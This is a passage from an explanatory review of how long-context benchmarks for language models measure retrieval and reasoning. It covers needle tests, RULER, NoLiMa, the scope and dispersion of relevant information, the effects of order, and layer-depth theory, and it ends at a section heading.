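# How the density and order of relevant information change what long-context benchmarks measure

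## What a long-context test asks for, and the needle test

A long-context benchmark gives a language model a long text and a task about it, then scores the answer. The text may be a novel, a stack of search results, a code repository or thousands of lines generated by a program. Developers publish scores on such benchmarks as evidence that a model can use all the text it accepts. Two benchmarks with equally long texts can require very different work, because an answer may depend on a single sentence or on nearly every page. In the best-known design, the needle-in-a-haystack test (or needle test), the answer depends on only one sentence, and many later designs are attempts to fix the test's flaws.

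### Tokens, the context window and attention

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own reply. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to one million and ten million, enough to take in a novel of 560,000 words in one pass. But a model may accept a million tokens and use them badly. Mai and Attia give this as the reason for testing how well models use long inputs in *HELM Long Context*, a public leaderboard run at Stanford.

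Most language models are Transformers, and a Transformer moves information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to that point and turns the comparisons into weights,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

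where $d$ is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values in proportion to the weights. A token 100,000 places back enters this sum in the same way as the token just before, so the model can reach it in one step. Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, call this random access, and they point out its price: every token meets every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the length. They also note that the weights always sum to one, which means that only a limited number of tokens can get a large weight at any one time, however long the text is.

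### From pass keys to needles

Mohtashami and Jaggi had built a form of attention that needs less computation, and they needed to show that a model using it could still find information far back in a text. Their test, now known as passkey retrieval, starts by telling the model that important information is hidden in a lot of irrelevant text. The rest of the text is mostly filler, which is irrelevant to the answer and does not resemble the relevant text. Here, the filler is a few short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") repeated many times. One line at a random point in the filler states a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, which the model has to give at the end. The original LLaMA 7B, an open model with a 2,048-token window, could do this at lengths slightly beyond its window but failed completely at longer ones. The version with the new attention still found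 the key at 32K tokens.

Later that year Greg Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, published code for a test with the same skeleton and more natural filler. It works like this:

1. Pick a fact that has nothing to do with the filler. This is the needle; Kamradt's was a sentence about San Francisco.
2. Assemble filler up to a chosen length. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham.
3. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, measured as a percentage of the way from the top of the text to the bottom.
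4. Ask a question that the needle answers, and have a second language model grade the reply.
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth, and draw the scores as a heat map, with length along one side, depth along the other and a colour for each score.

The heat map did much to make the test popular, since it shows at a glance where a model fails to recall the fact. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the two original maps. On 8 November 2023 he ran a version of GPT-4 with a 128K window at 15 lengths and 15 depths. At large lengths, its recall began to fail when the fact was 10% to 50% of the way through the text. Two weeks later he ran Claude 2.1 on a finer grid, 35 by 35, up to 200K tokens, and its accuracy fell progressively as the text grew. Even the longer GPT-4 contexts, which he repeated to get a larger sample, were run only twice, so a single cell rests on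 very few answers and only the broad regions of the map mean much.

Five months after Kamradt's first run, the 17 models that Hsieh, Sun and colleagues tested in *RULER* (2024) scored almost perfectly on the plain version, leaving little room for improvement.

### Why people liked it, and what it leaves out

The needle test takes very little work to build. A script writes the items, so nobody has to read a novel and compose questions about it, and the same script can produce a text of 2K or 2M tokens. Scoring is also automatic, and some versions don't even need a grading model. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives full credit on its retrieval tasks if the reply contains any word from a preset list of keywords. The model can't have learned an invented fact from its training data, so a correct answer has to come from the text.

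A 20-token needle in a 128,000-token context is about 0.016% of the text, and the model can ignore everything else. Li and colleagues argue that a lot of irrelevant filler makes a task easier, because the model can go to a few key points without really reading the rest. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of claims about recent novels, makes three more specific criticisms: the evidence can never be larger than the needle; the needle is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to retrieve; and the test is artificial, so it poorly represents what people do with long documents.

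Failing the needle test is much more informative than passing it, because a model that cannot find one plainly stated fact is unlikely to be able to combine forty of them.

### Does position matter?

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, July 2023) had already tested the effect of depth, the heat map's measure of where the relevant text sits. The study used 2,655 real queries to Google's search engine. For each query, the model received 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which held the answer. The others were distractors, text that resembles what the answer needs but is not needed itself. A search system had picked them as the most relevant passages without an answer in them. Liu and colleagues then moved the passage with the answer up and down the list, changing nothing else.

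Models were most accurate when the passage containing the answer came first or last and least accurate when it came in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and at its worst the model did worse with 20 or 30 passages than with none. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, which also shows why designers of needle tests prefer invented facts.

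A second experiment removed language almost entirely. Each model got up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while several other models again failed when the pair was in the middle. Putting the question before the data as well as after it made the task almost trivial, plausibly because each token can draw only on earlier ones, so a question that comes only at the end can't affect how the model processes the data. Repeating the question in the same way barely changed the results on the Wikipedia passages.

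These contexts were short by present standards, mostly a few thousand tokens, and later work has only partly reproduced the U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a broader benchmark, tested six depths at up to 128K tokens, using identifier lookup and three sets of trivia questions. Models generally favoured the most recent text. Some still favoured the beginning, but in long inputs models often did better with information in the middle than at the start. Position still mattered, but "lost in the middle" no longer describes the general pattern well.

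*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the dip to training data that never taught models that a crucial detail can appear anywhere in the context. Its remedy was to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, on synthetic questions that each required information from one or more segments of about 128 tokens, placed within texts of 4K to 32K tokens. This largely removed the dip on the paper's own probes, which suggests that the dip was due in good part to training and was not a fixed property of Transformer attention.

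### NoLiMa: a needle that shares no words with the question

In the standard test, the question repeats words from the needle. If the needle gives "the special magic number for long-context" and the question uses the same phrase, the model only has to match strings, which attention does very well. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One of its needles places a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The needle and the question share no key words, so the model has to use the general knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them while searching thousands of tokens of other text.

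GPT-4o, one of the best models Modarressi and colleagues tested, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32K tokens, a quarter of its advertised window. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. When the researchers put the matching words back into the question, accuracy held up far better at the same lengths, so the missing overlap caused much of the drop. Their results on position complicate the account above, because on the harder questions, which need two steps of association, the total length of the text mattered more than where the needle was.

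Modarressi and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-4.1 improve on these results but still decline with length. Small open models remain weak. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that on NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B drops from 36.7% at 4K tokens to 17.2% at 32K, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. A method that adjusts how the model encodes positions raises Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but they still decline with length. On a question-answering task in the same comparison, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B drops only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range.

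The relevant share of the text is equally tiny in NoLiMa and Kamradt's test, but the scores are very different. How hard a fact is to recognise therefore affects scores separately from how much of the text is relevant, and a comparison between a "one fact" test and a "many facts" test has to hold that difficulty constant.

### RULER: thirteen tasks in four groups

Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia instead kept the synthetic text and adjustable length, but changed what the model has to do with the text.

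| Group | Tasks | What the text contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | One or more needles in filler, or among other needles | The value or values asked for |
| Tracing | 1 | Assignments such as X2 = X1, scattered through filler | Every variable that holds a given value |
| Aggregation | 2 | A long list of words, some more frequent than others | The most frequent words |
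| Question answering | 2 | Paragraphs with the answer, among others from the same dataset | A short answer |

The retrieval tasks are more complicated versions of the needle test. In some, only one of several similar needles contains the answer, and the rest are distractors. In the most extreme version, the entire haystack is made of such needles. Other retrieval tasks require the model to return every value attached to one keyword, or to look up several keywords at once. In tracing, the model has to follow a chain of assignments from variable to variable. Aggregation differs most from the needle test because the relevant material makes up a large part of the input.

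In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. They counted a score as satisfactory if it exceeded 85.6%, the average that Llama2-7B, an older open model, reached at 4K. All 17 models had advertised context windows of 32K or more, but only about half exceeded that threshold at 32K. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at 4K to 81.2% at 128K, and Qwen2 72B fell from 96.9% to 53.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, still scoring 94.4% at 128K.

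In a closer study of one model, Yi-34B, replacing all the filler with distractor needles lowered the model's score by about 40 points at 256K tokens, even though the fact to be found was the same size. Raising the number of lookups from one to eight lowered the score by about 15 points. In one of the aggregation tasks, at 128K, the model stopped doing the task and copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example at the top of the prompt.

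RULER's average score hides some of this because eight of its 13 tasks test retrieval. A model that scored zero on both aggregation tasks and 100% on everything else would still average 85%. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. RULER does not report scores by position. They chose tasks that most models handle well at 4K tokens, so high scores at that length are partly by design. They also could not check whether tracing variables or counting words predicts performance on real documents, and they advise against preferring RULER to more realistic tests.

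The strongest recent models have little room left to improve on retrieval tests. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) combined three of RULER's harder needle tasks with an identifier lookup and ran this set at 512K tokens, four times RULER's original maximum. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had mostly saturated it. Among open models at 128K tokens, Gemma 4 31B reached 99.1% and Kimi Linear 98.4%, but GPT-OSS-120B reached only 52.6%. That last score may be partly an artefact, because reasoning models could write up to 16K tokens of working before the answer, and Yen and colleagues warn that input and working together can exceed the context window at this length.

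Their score covers only needle tasks, so it does not show how well current models do on RULER's tracing and aggregation tasks. But Mai and Attia's choice of tasks for the Stanford leaderboard in 2025 is consistent with the saturation result. They wanted tasks that would leave room for future models to improve, and from RULER they took the two question-answering tasks and none of the needle tasks.

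### A needle question and a summary of the same text

Suppose someone hides a pass key in a novel of 100,000 tokens and gives the whole text to a model twice, first asking for the pass key and then for a summary of the plot. The model needs only one line to find the pass key, and the result would be the same if the rest of the novel were blank. To summarize the plot, it needs something from almost every chapter, and it would get the story wrong if it skipped a third of them. The two tasks have the same length but differ in density, the share of the text that the answer depends on.

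The two requests also differ in whether order matters. Moving the pass key from page 3 to page 300 doesn't change the correct answer, though it may change the model's chance of finding it. Shuffling the chapters of a novel does change the plot, because a character might now forgive a betrayal that hasn't happened yet. Hsieh and colleagues offer their aggregation tasks as a proxy for summarisation because so much of the input is relevant. The comparison is fair for density but not for order, since the most frequent words in a list are the same however the list is arranged.

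## How density and order are defined, and what theory predicts

Until 2024, researchers mostly sorted long-context tasks by length, so finding a hidden pass key and summarizing a book could be put in the same category. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, proposed two further properties. Scope is the minimum amount of information a task requires, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find in the text.

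### Scope and dispersion

Goldman and colleagues explain the two properties with questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City:

| Question | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| What is the city's estimated population? | Small | Low |
| How many syllables does the article contain? | Large | Low |
| Did the mayor win office before or after Hurricane Sandy? | Small | Higher |
| What makes the city prominent in the world? | Large | High |

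You have to read the whole article to answer the syllable question, but you don't have to search for anything. The question about the mayor needs only two snippets, which are in different parts of the article.

Dispersion covers three separate things that make information harder to find: wording that obscures it, unneeded text between its pieces (sparsity), and fewer places where the text states it. In NoLiMa's opera-house example, the wording obscures the needle.

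Goldman and colleagues then placed published tasks on the two axes. Needle tests were low on both. Tests with several needles or multi-step questions were more dispersed but still small in scope. The tasks with the largest scope, such as RULER's word-frequency tasks, were artificial and easy to search. Book summaries came closest to being high on both, but the available datasets stopped at about 20,000 tokens. They concluded that tasks high on both axes were rare and the most worth building.

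The paper acknowledges that its approach is informal. Its chart involves "a good deal of subjective judgements", and the unit of scope could be tokens, sentences or table cells. The definitions are deliberately loose so that people in different fields can use them. The claim of rarity is therefore an informed reading of the literature in 2024, not a measurement.

Later benchmarks have used these terms just as loosely. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of legal search that depends on cross-references, describes itself as long-context in dispersion but not in scope. *LongBench Pro* (2026) more simply labels a task "full" if it needs evidence from several distant parts of the document and "partial" if it relies mainly on local passages. This mixes the amount of evidence with how spread out it is, since a question that needs one sentence from page 1 and one from page 300 would count as full.

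### Are scope and dispersion independent?

For texts of a fixed length, scope and dispersion are only partly independent, although Goldman and colleagues call them orthogonal, meaning that a task's position on one does not limit its position on the other. Let $L$ be the length of the text in tokens and $S$ the number of tokens needed for the answer, so that density is $S/L$. A text of 100,000 tokens has 99 unneeded tokens for every needed one when $S = 1{,}000$, one when $S = 50{,}000$, and none left to separate the needed pieces when $S = L$. Raising scope at a fixed length therefore always makes the information less sparse, and sparsity is one of the three components of dispersion.

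The other two components can still vary. A text can be relevant throughout and still be obscure, or state everything only once. So a very dense task can be high in dispersion, though not because of filler. The question about New York's prominence is hard because the reader has to judge what counts as a reason. Scope can also grow without changing sparsity if the text grows with it, so anyone who reports the effect of "more scope" has to say whether the length stayed the same.

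Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, replaced the informal axes with formulas. What they call scope is the share $S/L$, which is density under another name. For dispersion, they take the stretch from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, with length $H$, and compute

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

Dispersion is the fraction of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens has two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, at opposite ends of a stretch of 50,000 tokens. Its dispersion is 49,000/99,000, or about 0.49.

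Under this formula, the link between the two properties tends to run the other way, with more evidence usually meaning more dispersion. If short passages fall at random places, two of them span a third of the text on average and ten span about 82%. So whether the axes are independent depends on the formula. This one also ignores obscure wording and repetition, and it gives the same value to evidence at the two ends of a text as to evidence spread evenly through it.

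Qin and colleagues add a third property, reasoning depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, to say which of two films came out first, a reader looks up two dates and compares them. The depth is two because neither lookup depends on the other.

The study measured density, reasoning depth and dispersion on 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with texts of 32K to 256K tokens, and ran four models on them. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles of each property within a task, with the other properties held constant, the predicted score fell by 2.1 points for density, 1.6 for reasoning depth and 1.1 for dispersion, compared with 1.7 for length. The effects were roughly additive, though longer texts lowered scores by about 0.9 points more when the evidence was broad or dispersed.

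These effects are small, but about as large as the effect of length, which most benchmarks vary. They are also correlations. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did slightly better on questions with more evidence. The two models that annotated reasoning depth agreed on only 66% of the questions. The median question needed just 0.66% of its text, so the study compares sparse tasks with slightly less sparse ones and provides little evidence about dense ones.

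### Three meanings of "order"

People use "order" for at least three different things in this field, and a test can involve any of them without the others.

A task is order-sensitive if its correct answer changes when someone rearranges the relevant items, as with the plot of the shuffled novel.

A task is non-sequential if a reader with a small memory can't solve it in one front-to-back reading, because they learn what to look for next only after finding something else.

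Arrangement is where the relevant items and the distractors are placed, whether clustered, scattered or sorted. Changing it doesn't change the correct answer but may change how often a model finds it. *Lost in the Middle* varied only arrangement, as does one comparison in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026). In that comparison, models had to find a run of five alphabetically sorted words in a list of about 128,000 tokens, which also contained eight decoys, each a run of five words with one pair out of order. The decoys were either scattered through the list or clustered around the right answer. Jain and Velingker report that such changes in structure had a large effect on accuracy.

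### One warehouse log, six questions

A hypothetical warehouse log has 1,000 lines of about 20 tokens each, or about 20,000 tokens in total. Each line starts with a random code so that other lines can refer to it. Changing what the lines record and what the question asks can vary density and order separately while keeping the length the same.

| | Order is irrelevant | Order-sensitive, one reading is enough | Non-sequential |
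|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Which box does line R7 mention? | Five lines record moves of box 12. Which shelf is it on now? | Line R7 puts box 12 on the same shelf as the box in line K2, further up. K2 refers in the same way to D9, and D9 names a shelf. Which shelf is it? |
| Dense | How many lines record a damaged box? | Ten shelves hold one box each, and every line swaps the boxes on two shelves. What is on each shelf at the end? | The same 1,000 swaps, but with the lines shuffled, each naming the swap that came before it. What is on each shelf at the end? |

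People most easily misjudge the cell with the swaps in their original order. The answer depends on the order of the swaps. Suppose shelves 1, 2 and 3 hold boxes A, B and C. Swapping shelves 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 leaves B, C, A, while doing the same two swaps in reverse order leaves C, A, B. But a reader can still find the answer without looking back, by updating a list of ten boxes at each line until the end of the log.

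In the shuffled version, the reader has to jump around, but the order of the lines no longer affects the answer because the codes now give the sequence of the swaps. A benchmark described only as "order-dependent" could be either version.

The wording of the question also affects density. If it asked for the contents of one shelf, a reader could trace that box backward from the last swap. Each swap involves two of the ten shelves, so only about 200 of the 1,000 lines would be relevant.

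Density also leaves out the effort it can take to rule out text that the answer doesn't draw on. In the question about box 12, the latest of the box's five moves settles the answer, but the reader can't know that it is the latest without checking the remaining lines. Jain and Velingker treat this kind of checking as a separate difficulty. In one experiment, they asked for any run of words that met certain conditions, and then for all such runs, although the text always contained exactly one. The correct answer was the same both times, yet most models were much less accurate on the second question. Claude Opus was the exception and improved.

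### A reader with a small memory

An example with three links, A→B, B→C and C→D, shows why some tasks need several readings. The question is where someone who starts at A ends up. Suppose the reader can remember only one name, the place reached so far.

If the text lists the links in forward order (A→B, B→C, C→D), the reader gets from A to D in one pass. In reverse order (C→D, B→C, A→B), the reader is looking for A, so the first two links don't help and the reader reaches only B on the first pass. Getting to C takes a second pass, and getting to D takes a third. A reader who can store all three links needs only one pass in either order.

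A reader can join the reversed links by working backward from D only if it knows that C→D belongs to the chain. If the text also contains several hundred links that lead elsewhere, the reader can't tell which ones to keep. With $k$ links in reverse order, it must then either read the text $k$ times or use memory that grows with the length of the text.

A reader who remembers the ten shelves and the code of the last swap needs about 500 passes on average through the shuffled warehouse log, because the next swap lies further down the page about half the time. A fully reversed log would take 1,000 passes.

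Recurrent language models, such as Mamba, are readers of this kind, because they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, studied how order affects them, using the problem of finding which items two lists share. A one-pass reader has to store the first list to compare it with the second, so the task needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. The small recurrent models they trained on this task were more accurate when the shorter list came first. Similarly, a model answering a question about a document needs to keep only one fact if the question comes first, but all of them if it comes last.

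As a remedy, Arora and colleagues gave the model the document and the question twice. This added 11 points on average across 16 recurrent models and six tasks. However, a Transformer they trained for comparison also improved, from 47.8% to 57.8%. Limited memory can't explain that gain, because a Transformer doesn't have to choose what to store. The gain more likely comes from letting the model process the document after the question, which also helped in the identifier test in *Lost in the Middle*.

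### Why dependent steps may matter more than distance

A Transformer doesn't need repeated passes over the log, because attention reaches every earlier line directly. But each layer builds its attention queries from the output of the layer below, so a lookup that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. Because the number of layers is the same for every input, the theory predicts that the number of dependent steps will limit a Transformer more than the distance between them.

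Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, made this precise with a task called $k$-hop. In the first hop, the model starts from the last letter of a string, finds the most recent earlier copy of that letter, and moves to the letter just after it. Each further hop repeats this from the new position. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a" and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

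Sanford and colleagues proved that a Transformer needs no more than $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers to follow $k$ hops, because it can process all positions in the string at the same time. Once every position holds the destination of one hop, the next layer can look up the information stored at that destination to find where two hops lead. Each further layer doubles the number of hops again, to four, then eight. If a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing holds, a Transformer of modest size can't do much better than this logarithmic growth. A recurrent model needs either $k$ layers or, when $k$ is small, a memory nearly as large as the text.

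They also trained small Transformers on strings of 100 letters. Those with four layers handled up to four hops, those with five up to eight, and those with six up to 16, as the formula predicts.

A later note by the same three researchers, *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), proved that a single layer would have to be exponentially larger than the two-layer model to follow even one hop. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) sharpened the limit for several hops, showing that one attention-only layer with $k$ heads (attention mechanisms that run side by side) can't follow $k+1$ hops.

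For deeper models, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) describes a task on which the doubling shortcut fails. The model has to apply $L$ functions one after another, but the text lists them in reverse order, and each later step also needs part of a query that comes at the end. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the model can't compute intermediate results in advance. The paper proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a model with $L$ layers must grow as a power of the text's length to do the task, while a small model with $L + 1$ layers can do it. If tokens could also attend to later ones, about $\log L$ layers would be enough.

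These results don't show that a current model must fail at a chain of four references. Chen and colleagues' bound applies to models whose size, measured as heads times head dimension times numerical precision, is below $n^{2^{-4L}}$ for $L$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens. With two layers and a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, which every real model exceeds. The bound describes growth as $n$ tends to infinity. Sanford and colleagues' formula implies that 32 layers could in principle follow more than a billion hops.

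A network may not learn from ordinary text everything it could represent. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (2025) found evidence that more hops need more layers, but gave no general proof for plain $k$-hop lookup.

Reasoning tokens loosen the limit because once a model writes the result of a step into the text, the next step can use all the layers again. With $L$ written steps, a single layer is enough for Chen and colleagues' task.

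### Counting can be harder than following a chain

Depth theory predicts little about the damaged boxes, where no lookup depends on another. Another line of theory concerns how much information has to travel from one part of the text to the rest. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) imagine cutting a text at an arbitrary point. To answer, the model can use everything after the cut, plus a limited-size summary and a few individual tokens from before it. They then ask how large the summary must be and how many tokens the model needs.

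Looking up one line requires the model to pick out only one token, however long the log is. Deciding whether most lines record damage requires a summary large enough to hold the running count, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ lines. Picking out individual tokens doesn't help with this task unless the model can pick out nearly all of them. For following links through a network whose connections appear in any order, the requirement grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of links.

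When the swaps are in their original order, surprisingly little information has to cross a cut. Ten boxes can stand on ten shelves in 3,628,800 ways, so 22 bits describe the state at any cut, whether the log has a thousand lines or a million. But this framework allows unlimited computation on each side of the cut, and the number of layers needed to track the boxes also depends on how the changes combine algebraically.

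Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude without reasoning tokens. The models mostly did well on the problems with constant requirements. On the others, none beat guessing at 200 items. The pattern also held for hotel reviews, where finding one negative review was much easier than judging whether most were positive. The theory correctly predicts which tasks are harder, but its explanation is less certain. A count up to 200 fits in eight bits, so either these models can pass along very little information or they fail at counting for some other reason. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know the root cause.

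Reasoning tokens help here as well, since any solvable problem can be broken into steps that each need little information, though there may be many steps. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, proved that the number of reasoning tokens needed for a majority count must grow in proportion to the length of the input. The number needed to follow a chain of pointers only has to grow with the number of links. If the warehouse log grows from 1,000 lines to 100,000, following the chain from R7 to D9 should take about as much written reasoning as before, while counting the damaged boxes should take 100 times as much.

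GPT-5.2 behaved roughly as predicted on the tasks where the requirement grows with the input. With reasoning, it was nearly always right on inputs of up to about 100 items, and the number of reasoning tokens grew linearly with input size. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. These inputs were tiny for a long-context test, which makes the failures without reasoning more striking and any projection to a million tokens less certain.

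### How the work grows with length

What happens when the same kind of task gets a longer text? Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, a paper mainly about letting models call themselves on parts of a text, sort tasks by how the amount of work grows:

- In a needle test the work is constant, because there is one needle in 10,000 tokens and still one in a million.
- In counting it is linear. Twice as many lines means twice as many lines to classify.
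- In listing pairs it can be quadratic. A log of 1,000 lines has 499,500 pairs of lines and a log of 2,000 lines has 1,999,000, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the pairs to consider.

GPT-5 scored 44% on the counting-type task at 131K tokens and 0.1% on the version with pairs at only 32K. Part of the gap may come from having to write out long lists of pairs. The effort needed to understand the text can also grow more slowly than the number of pairs. To list all pairs of lines about damaged boxes, a careful reader would classify each line once and then pair the matching lines mechanically.

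Counting and pairing both use nearly every line, so density doesn't distinguish between them. It does distinguish both from the needle test, whose density shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Benchmarks that lengthen their texts with filler therefore test something different from benchmarks that add relevant lines, even if both plot accuracy against length.

Small errors also add up. Suppose that a model classifies each line of the log correctly 99.9% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It gets a single line right 99.9% of the time and ten lines all right 99% of the time. For 1,000 lines the chance is

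$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A model would need about 99.99% accuracy per line to get all 1,000 right nine times out of ten. Scope matters here, not density, because 1,000 relevant lines give the same 37% whether they fill the whole text or a fiftieth of it.

The final answer can be right even when some steps are wrong. In a count, one missed box and one false alarm cancel out, and if errors in the two directions are equally likely, the total is right about 47% of the time. Errors cancel less often with the swaps, because a wrong swap usually leaves two boxes in the wrong places for the rest of the log. In either case, a model's score on a dense task can fall steeply as the text grows, even if the model reads the thousandth line as well as the first. Only a larger drop than this arithmetic predicts would show that length itself reduces accuracy.

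## Experiments that vary how much of the text matters

An experimenter can change density by varying the amount of needed text or the total length. Some experiments keep both fixed and only replace one kind of unneeded text with another.

| What the experimenter does | Length | Needed text | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds filler around a fixed task | Rises | Same | Falls |
| Replaces filler with distractors | Same | Same | Same |
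| Asks a broader question about the same text | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Adds relevant items and no filler | Rises | Rises | Stays near 100% |

Only asking a broader question raises the density of relevant information without changing the text's length, and broader questions usually take more reasoning to answer. None of these designs changes density alone, so how to interpret a lower score depends on what else changed.

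### Adding filler to a short problem

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer inputs hurt a model's performance even when it can easily find the information it needs. They used four kinds of short problems: school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, small programming tasks, and an invented task in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. They put the evidence for each problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between.

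In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question, and only a perfect copy counted. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems without an error at 30,000 tokens, about as many as in the short version. Its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. The scores improved but remained below those on the short problems. The researchers then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, except that their position numbers were up to 30,000 apart. Llama's score dropped from 97% to 47% on the variable sums and from 57.3% to 7.3% on the programming tasks. Mistral-7B lost between 7.9 and 34 points, depending on the task.

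Irrelevant text can't explain those drops, because the model couldn't see any. One plausible cause is that models rarely see evidence so far from the question during training. But distance doesn't fully explain the drops, because the two models still lost up to 20% and 17% when the blank space came before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question.

Scores generally fell much less for larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics, 3.1 on the programming, 1 on the exam questions and nothing on the variable sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. A Claude model was an outlier, losing 67.6 points on the exam questions.

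A model that can recite a text on request may not use it when solving a problem. Du and colleagues therefore had Mistral copy out the evidence first, then solve the problem from that copy alone in a fresh prompt. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without the essays. The method works only if the model can find the evidence.

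Adding filler reduced the relevant share of the text from nearly all of it to about 1% or less, and scores fell. The added length is a more likely cause than the lower density, so the drop isn't good evidence that sparse tasks are harder than dense ones. Comparing any sparse test with a dense test of a different length can confuse the two effects in the same way.

### Replacing filler with distractors

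Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, kept the length fixed and varied the text that didn't contain the answer. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, shuffled among enough other passages to reach a chosen length of up to 128K tokens. Some of the other passages were distractors. A keyword search picked these for the question, and GPT-4o-mini checked that they didn't contain the answer. The rest were filler, either random Wikipedia passages or the same "The grass is green" sentences used in passkey retrieval. The researchers raised the share of distractors from 0% to 100% and ran 200 questions at each setting.

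For Qwen2.5-7B, on real Google queries with the repeated sentences as filler, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total performance loss, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm. The first distractors also caused a disproportionate share of the loss in all but a few of the other combinations of model, dataset and length.

Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve through attention. Because attention weights sum to one, passages compete for them. If $p$ is the share of distractors, the weight on the needed passage is roughly

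$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

where $a$ is the pull of the unneeded text if it were all filler, $b$ its pull if it were all distractors, and $c$ the pull of the instructions. If $b$ is far larger than $a$, the term $pb$ dominates as soon as $p$ is more than a few percent.

To check this, they measured Llama-3.1-8B's attention in the few heads that do most of the retrieving. A token in a distractor had on average about 340 times the pull of a token in the repeated sentences. At that ratio, when distractors make up 10% of the unneeded text, they account for about 97% of its pull, and the weight on the needed passage falls to about 3% of its original value. It falls to 0.3% when all the unneeded passages are distractors. Attention accounts for the accuracy curve's general shape better than for its exact size, since the formula puts nearly all of the loss of attention between zero and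 10% distractors, but only 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy loss occurs in that range.

A second set of tests measured the effect of removing unwanted passages, as many search systems do before passing text to a model. One series started at 131K tokens with 80% distractors and removed distractors step by step. Another started with 80% filler and removed filler. Performance improved about equally in both series down to 47K tokens. The results differed only near 27K, where distractors made up 3% of the text in the first series and 97% in the second. Over most of the range, then, shortening the text helped and what was removed hardly mattered, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that length harms performance.

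The needed passage was 100 to 150 tokens long, or about 0.1% of a 128K text, regardless of the mix of text around it. The main experiment therefore does not test whether dense tasks are harder. It does show that two tests of equal length and density can differ greatly in difficulty, and that a few distractors may be enough to cause most of the difference.

### Asking a broader question about the same text

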